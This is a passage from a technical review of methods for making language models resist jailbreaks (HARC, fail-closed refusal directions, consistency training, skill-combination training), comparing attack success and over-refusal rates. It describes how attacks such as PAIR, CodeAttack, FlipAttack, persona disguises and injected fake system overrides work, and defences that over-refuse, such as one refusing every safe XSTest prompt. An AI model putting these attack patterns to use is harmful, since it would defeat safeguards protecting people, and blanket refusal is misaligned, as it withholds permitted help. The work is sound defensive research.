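where m is a margin that both cosines should reach. Take an invented margin of 0.5 and a request with cosines of 0.6 for harm and 0.1 for refusal. The first term is zero and the second is 0.4, so training raises the refusal signal. For harmless requests, the loss penalises any positive cosine. Similar terms apply to the first 32 tokens of the answer, and two more losses teach the model to refuse in words and to keep its behaviour on harmless text close to the original.

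The two terms in the formula are separate, and nothing in it makes one signal cause the other. Training raises both signals on harmful requests and lowers both on harmless ones. Chua and colleagues call this coupling but acknowledge that it is indirect. It arises because the method keeps refitting the directions while the model changes.

The harmful requests come from the circuit-breaker training set and the harmless ones from UltraChat. The main tests use four attacks that the model was not trained on: PAIR, PAP, DeepInception and CodeAttack. The control is ordinary fine-tuning on the same data.

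| Model and training | PAIR | PAP | DeepInception | CodeAttack | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 47.0% | 65.5% | 24.5% | 35.0% | 10.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 4.7% | 3.7% | 9.0% | 45.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HARC | 6.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 29.0% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 74.8% | 72.8% | 63.7% | 41.7% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned | 15.7% | 27.5% | 9.0% | 50.5% | 33.9% |
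| Qwen2.5 7B, HARC | 14.0% | 4.0% | 1.0% | 34.0% | 2.6% |

Ordinary fine-tuning did about as well as HARC against PAIR. But the fine-tuned models also refused a quarter to a third of XSTest's safe prompts, so greater caution could explain much of their improvement. Greater caution can't explain the improvement from HARC, because the HARC-trained models refused fewer safe prompts than the original models did. An artifact shortcut is also an unlikely explanation, because HARC's training data contained no jailbreaks. These results are fairly good evidence that the chat models could already recognise many reworded harmful requests, and that ordinary refusal training made poor use of that ability.

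It is harder to tell which part of HARC produces the improvement. The fine-tuned control lacks the loss that keeps behaviour on harmless text unchanged, which Chua and colleagues weight most heavily. That loss may account for much of the gap in over-refusal, whatever the harm and refusal terms contribute. In their ablations, training at only the prompt stage or only the answer stage reduced attacks about as well as training at both, but the full version had the lowest over-refusal.

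In the same results, RepBend, a rival method that bends activations along safety directions, lowered the average ASR on Qwen2.5 7B to 1.9%, compared with 13.3% for HARC. But it also refused every prompt in XSTest, which is a clear case of blanket refusal.

CodeAttack remained the exception. Ordinary fine-tuning made it more successful, and HARC reduced its success rate only slightly. Chua and colleagues attribute this to the loss having almost no gradient when activations are nearly at right angles to its directions, but their formula implies the reverse. The gradient of cos(h, v) with respect to h has length √(1 − cos²)/‖h‖, which is greatest at right angles. A simpler explanation is that the training data contained plain requests, and what the model learned from them didn't carry over to a request hidden in code. HARC did better on Llama 3.1 70B, cutting CodeAttack's success rate from 68.8%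 to 24.2% and those of the other three attacks to under 1%.

Chua and colleagues describe their jailbreaks as static and did not test an attacker who knows how HARC works. Such an attacker might look for prompts that keep both cosines low, as CodeAttack prompts already do, although CodeAttack was not designed for that purpose.

### Several refusal directions instead of one

Fail-closed alignment extends the idea behind ReFAT to many directions. Each round of training finds a direction whose removal disables refusal, then removes it from harmful requests along with every direction found in earlier rounds, and trains the model to refuse anyway. If the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions found so far, the removal is

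h′ = h − QQᵀh.

Coalson and Hong ran ten rounds on each of five chat models, using no jailbreak prompts. As a control, they trained a version of Llama 3 8B with only the latest direction removed in each round, so it could still rely on the earlier ones. When they ablated all ten directions after training, harmful answers rose to 97% in the control and 1% in the fail-closed model. The fail-closed model had evidently learned to refuse without any of those directions.

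The average attack success rate across six jailbreak attacks was 1.6%, compared with 2.1% for latent adversarial training. The difference fell just short of statistical significance. The researchers reran GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR against each defended model, and PAIR never succeeded more than 4% of the time.

Training reduced compliance with harmless requests more than the paper's summary suggests. The headline compliance rate of 88.5% averages XSTest with ordinary instructions, which the models nearly always answer. On XSTest alone, average compliance fell from 92.4% to 79.6%, even though 200 of the benchmark's prompts were in the training data. Greater caution may therefore explain part of the robustness, though not for Qwen2.5 14B, whose XSTest compliance rose slightly while PAIR's success rate fell from 27% to 1%.

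More refusal directions also don't guarantee better recognition of harm. FlipAttack, the most cipher-like attack in these tests, reverses the word order of a request and asks the model to restore it. It still succeeded 21.5% of the time on Gemma 2 9B, while latent training and another single-direction method stopped it completely. If a model doesn't recognize a disguised request as harmful, none of its refusal directions will be activated.

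### Pairing a request with its disguise

The methods so far never show the model a disguise. Consistency training does, and teaches the model to treat a disguised request as it treats the plain one. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared two versions. Let c be a plain request and d the same request in disguise. Output consistency first records the model's own answer y to c, then trains the model to give y in response to d, with the loss −log p(y | d). Activation consistency uses

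the average of ‖h(d) − h₀(c)‖² over layers and shared tokens,

where h₀ comes from the original model and stays fixed. Only the tokens at the end that both prompts have in common count, since training on other positions proved unstable.

If every disguised request in training is harmful, either loss can reach its minimum of zero in two different ways. In the three-number model, the plain harmful request is at (6, 1, 1) and the persona version is at (2, 5, 1), a squared distance of 32. The model could learn to undo the persona's effect by adding (4, −4, 0). A pancake request in the same persona would then move from (−2, 5, 1) to (2, 1, 1), and the model would answer it. Or the model could learn to map every request with a persona to (6, 1, 1), and would then refuse the pancake request.

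Irpan and colleagues' jailbreak data had this gap. They disguised HarmBench requests with role-play prompts, prefixes, suffixes and long lists of harmless tasks, and kept 830 to 1,330 pairs per model in which the model refused the plain request and answered the disguised one. They tested on two sets of harmful jailbreaks, one built from ClearHarm requests and one taken from WildGuardTest, and on disguised harmless requests from WildJailbreak.

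| Model and training | ClearHarm ASR | WildGuardTest ASR | XSTest answered | Disguised harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, original | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, output consistency | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, activation consistency | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B, original | 76.4% | 55.5% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B, output consistency | 11.0% | 18.4% | 93.0% | 89.4% |
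| Gemma 3 27B, activation consistency | 56.3% | 38.7% | 94.2% | 100.0% |

Output consistency nearly eliminated the ClearHarm jailbreaks on Gemini, but the model then refused about a quarter of the disguised harmless requests, compared with 2% before. Compliance on XSTest's undisguised prompts fell by less than half as much. Gemma 3 27B showed a milder version of this pattern, as its compliance fell almost eight points on disguised harmless requests and did not change on XSTest. An artifact shortcut would produce this pattern, whereas general caution should have affected both kinds of harmless request, and greater sensitivity to alarming words should have shown up mainly on XSTest.

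The samples are small, with 86 XSTest prompts and 105 disguised ones. Gemini's drop on disguised requests is well outside the margin of error, but its drop on XSTest isn't. In the three Gemma models besides Gemma 3 27B, the differences were too small to draw conclusions from. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless examples to the training mix would fix the over-refusal. They left those examples out to compare the methods on their own.

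Activation consistency had almost no such side effect but stopped far fewer attacks. Irpan and colleagues speculate that it produces a detector of unsafe prompts that is precise but misses many of them. It did best on Gemma 2 27B, cutting ClearHarm ASR from 71.3% to 13.5% while compliance on both harmless sets rose slightly. This is about as close as any result in the paper comes to what invariant harm recognition predicts, though a firmer conclusion would need more disguised attacks in the harmless test.

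The low ASRs combine results on seen and unseen jailbreaks, so they can't show how well either method handles a new attack family. The attacks were also fixed in advance.

The two methods change the model differently. In separate experiments on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion, training Gemma 3 4B for output consistency made its answers to the plain and altered prompts more alike but moved its activations for them further apart. A model can therefore respond to a disguised request as it does to the plain one while representing the two differently.

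Later work suggests that the gains from output consistency are less dependable. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 27B on jailbreak pairs and measured an ASR of 51% on ClearHarm, against 49% for the untrained model. Irpan and colleagues had reported 11%, but Gautam, Shah and colleagues used different jailbreaks and trained only a low-rank adapter, and either change might explain the difference. They also trained the model to stay calm when a user kept rejecting its answers, and ASR on ClearHarm rose to 87%. Consistency training spreads whatever behaviour its target answers contain, including a willingness to keep engaging.

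### A trained attacker, and what it left out

Reasoning models have another vulnerability, because they may recognise a request as harmful and then reason their way to answering it. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, applied both kinds of consistency training to five such models. The activation loss covers only about six tokens, which are the formatting between the user's message and the start of the model's reasoning. Each model was trained on about 100 pairs of a plain harmful request and a successful adversarial rewrite, plus 100 ordinary instructions.

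They trained a seven-billion-parameter language model as the attacker, using reinforcement learning against each defended model separately. They trained it on 15 harmful behaviours, the benchmark's term for what a request asks for, and gave it a higher reward the more harmful the target's answer was. In testing, the attacker had eight sessions of five attempts on each behaviour, and one harmful answer among the 40 counted as a success.

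| Model | No defence | Output consistency | Activation consistency | Change in MMLU, activation consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 100% | 30% | 0% | −5.3 points |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 100% | 36% | 14% | −3.5 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% | 15% | 0% | −5.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 94% | 1% | 1% | −7.9 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 88% | 57% | 33% | −2.7 |

Cutting the attack success rate from 100% to zero is impressive when the attacker was trained on the defended model. A model would find it hard to do this by memorising stock phrases, because the attacker would learn to avoid them. The two methods also rank in the opposite order to the one Irpan and colleagues found with Gemini's reasoning switched off.

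However, the researchers held out behaviours rather than an attack family. They split 200 HarmBench behaviours into training and test halves, so a model might train on rewrites about one crime and face rewrites about another. The training rewrites came from PAIR or from published collections of PAIR attacks. The attacker also started from examples in PAIR's style and had instructions to write framings and scenarios, which is what PAIR produces. The result shows protection against new readable rewordings on new subjects, but not whether that protection extends to suffixes, ciphers or translations.

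In a separate experiment in the same paper, Shah and colleagues trained models to ignore prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in text the model is processing. The training examples used simple insertions and forged replies, while the trained attacker started from a wider range of tricks, such as fake system overrides. Activation consistency still let through 59% of test cases on Qwen3 8B and 96% on Gemma 4. The defence held less well where the attacker's methods overlapped less with training, which gives some reason for caution. However, this isn't a direct test of jailbreak defences, because injection is a different problem from recognising harm.

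Over-refusal is the larger gap. A model could keep most of its MMLU score while refusing every request that opens with "As a chemistry teacher". The training data would not discourage this, because the only disguised requests in it were harmful. To rule this out, researchers could put harmless requests, such as one for a pancake recipe, in the attacker's framings and check whether the model refuses them.

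In another experiment, Shah and colleagues replaced the defended models' reasoning with reasoning from the undefended model that argued for compliance. The activation-trained models still refused at least 98% of jailbreaks, whereas most of the output-trained models complied. Qwen3 8B refused even when its answer already began with a compliant sentence. The decision to refuse thus seems to precede the model's reasoning. The experiment doesn't show what triggers the refusal, because a model would behave this way whether it had recognised the harm or a PAIR-style prompt.

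### More disguises in training

Training on a broader range of prompts is a more direct response to failures on unseen attacks. Hu and colleagues' distributional adversarial training adds prompts generated by the diffusion language model described earlier. These prompts are mostly natural language, so the model has no jumbled text to use as a shortcut, and their wording varies much more than that of benchmark prompts.

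This method has the opposite weakness to R2D2's. If training treats every generated prompt as one to refuse, even the milder ones, the model learns to refuse mild requests near dangerous subjects, and this over-refusal lowers its ASR. Success on more prompts from the same generator would be weak evidence of invariance because they share the style of the training prompts. Past-tense and translated requests, which Hu and colleagues cite as the unsolved problem, would be a better test.

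*Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2026) explains unseen jailbreaks as sparse combinations of skills that appeared in earlier ones, and trains models on many combinations of skills. In general terms, if an attack is a vector a and the known skills are the columns of a matrix D, a sparse explanation is a list of weights w, nearly all zero, that makes Dw close to a. For example, a jailbreak that casts the model as a pastry chef, sets the scene in a novel and dictates the first words of the answer could be new only in how it combines three known skills.

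If this account is right, developers can prepare for many future attacks without predicting each one. But a model could get the same benefit by learning a list of artifacts. A hypothetical catalogue of 40 skills allows 40 + 780 + 9,880 = 10,700 attacks that use one, two or three of them. A model with a detector for each skill would refuse all of these attacks, regardless of what they requested. Its low ASR on new combinations would be generalisation in a sense, but about how requests are disguised rather than whether they are harmful.

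Leaving one skill out of training would help to distinguish these possibilities. Researchers could remove every past-tense rewording, including those combined with other skills, and then test the model on requests whose only disguise is the past tense. A model that recognizes intent should resist these requests about as well as it resists the disguises it was trained on, while one that relies on a catalogue of artifacts should have little protection. Researchers could also make a graded comparison using the distance ‖a − Dw‖, which measures how poorly known skills explain an attack. If ASR rises steadily with that distance, the model relies on the catalogue. The test would need to be limited to disguises that the original model can understand, because an attack also fails when the model can't decode the request.

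Harmless requests would also provide evidence. Suppose a trained model refuses 5% of plain recipe requests, 20% of those with one skill applied and 45% of those with three. The rise would show that the skills themselves make the model more likely to refuse. If the rate stayed at 5% regardless of the number of skills, that would be hard to reconcile with the model relying on a catalogue of skills. A constant rate of 45% would indicate blanket refusal.

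A large catalogue could still be a good way to train invariance if training also applied each combination to harmless requests and required the model to answer them. The right response would then depend on intent, and none of the 40 detectors would predict it. DeShortcut-Align used this method for alarming words, and *Refusing Intent, Not Form* used it for wrappers.

### Comparing the results

The table sets out one representative result for each method with comparable measurements. Changes run from the original model to the trained one.

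| Method and model | Attack and ASR | Attack family in training | Attack generated against the trained model | Refusal of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFAT, Mistral 7B | PAIR, 69.7% to 21.8% | No | Yes | XSTest, 7.6% to 11.6% |
| HARC, Llama 3.1 8B | PAIR, 47.0% to 6.0% | No | Described as static | XSTest, 10.9% to 3.5% |
| Fail-closed, Llama 3 8B | PAIR, 18.5% to 1.5% | No | Yes | XSTest, 2.0% to 8.0% |
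| Output consistency, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Mixed jailbreaks, 67.8% to 2.9% | Partly | No | Disguised, 1.9% to 26.9% |
| Activation consistency, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Mixed jailbreaks, 67.8% to 52.2% | Partly | No | Disguised, 1.9% to 4.8% |
| Activation consistency, Qwen3 8B | Trained attacker, 100% to 0% | Yes | Yes | Not measured |

The rows don't rank the defences, and even results for the same defence differ widely between papers. For latent adversarial training on Llama 3 8B, Yu and colleagues reported a 20.7% success rate for PAIR and 98% compliance on XSTest, while Coalson and Hong reported 5.5% and 60%. Yu and colleagues tested a version that its developers had released, and Coalson and Hong also used official releases where they could. Hu and colleagues reported 44% compliance on XSTest for the same kind of training.

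The different judging methods probably explain part of this. Yu and colleagues averaged three classifiers built to detect harmful answers, and also used them to measure XSTest compliance. Such classifiers may miss refusals of harmless questions, because those refusals aren't harmful. Coalson and Hong instead searched the answers for stock refusal phrases. The same classifiers scored both ReFAT and plain refusal training, so this problem doesn't invalidate the comparison between them, but ReFAT could over-refuse a good deal more than its XSTest figures suggest.

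The base model also affects how effective a method can appear. In Yu and colleagues' tests, PAIR succeeded 69.7% of the time against the original Mistral 7B and 29.9% against the original Llama 3 8B, so ReFAT's 48-point reduction on Mistral would have been impossible on Llama 3. HARC and activation consistency also depend on how well the starting model already recognizes harm, since they copy or strengthen its existing signals. R2D2 started from a base model without safety training, and none of these methods has been shown to work on such a model.

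Attack budgets also differ. Irpan and colleagues counted single responses to fixed prompts, while Shah and colleagues gave their attacker 40 attempts at each behaviour. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of working, at least one of the 40 would succeed 87% of the time. Output consistency on Gemini could therefore be a weaker defence than activation consistency on Qwen3 1.7B, despite its lower attack success rate (2.9% against 14%).
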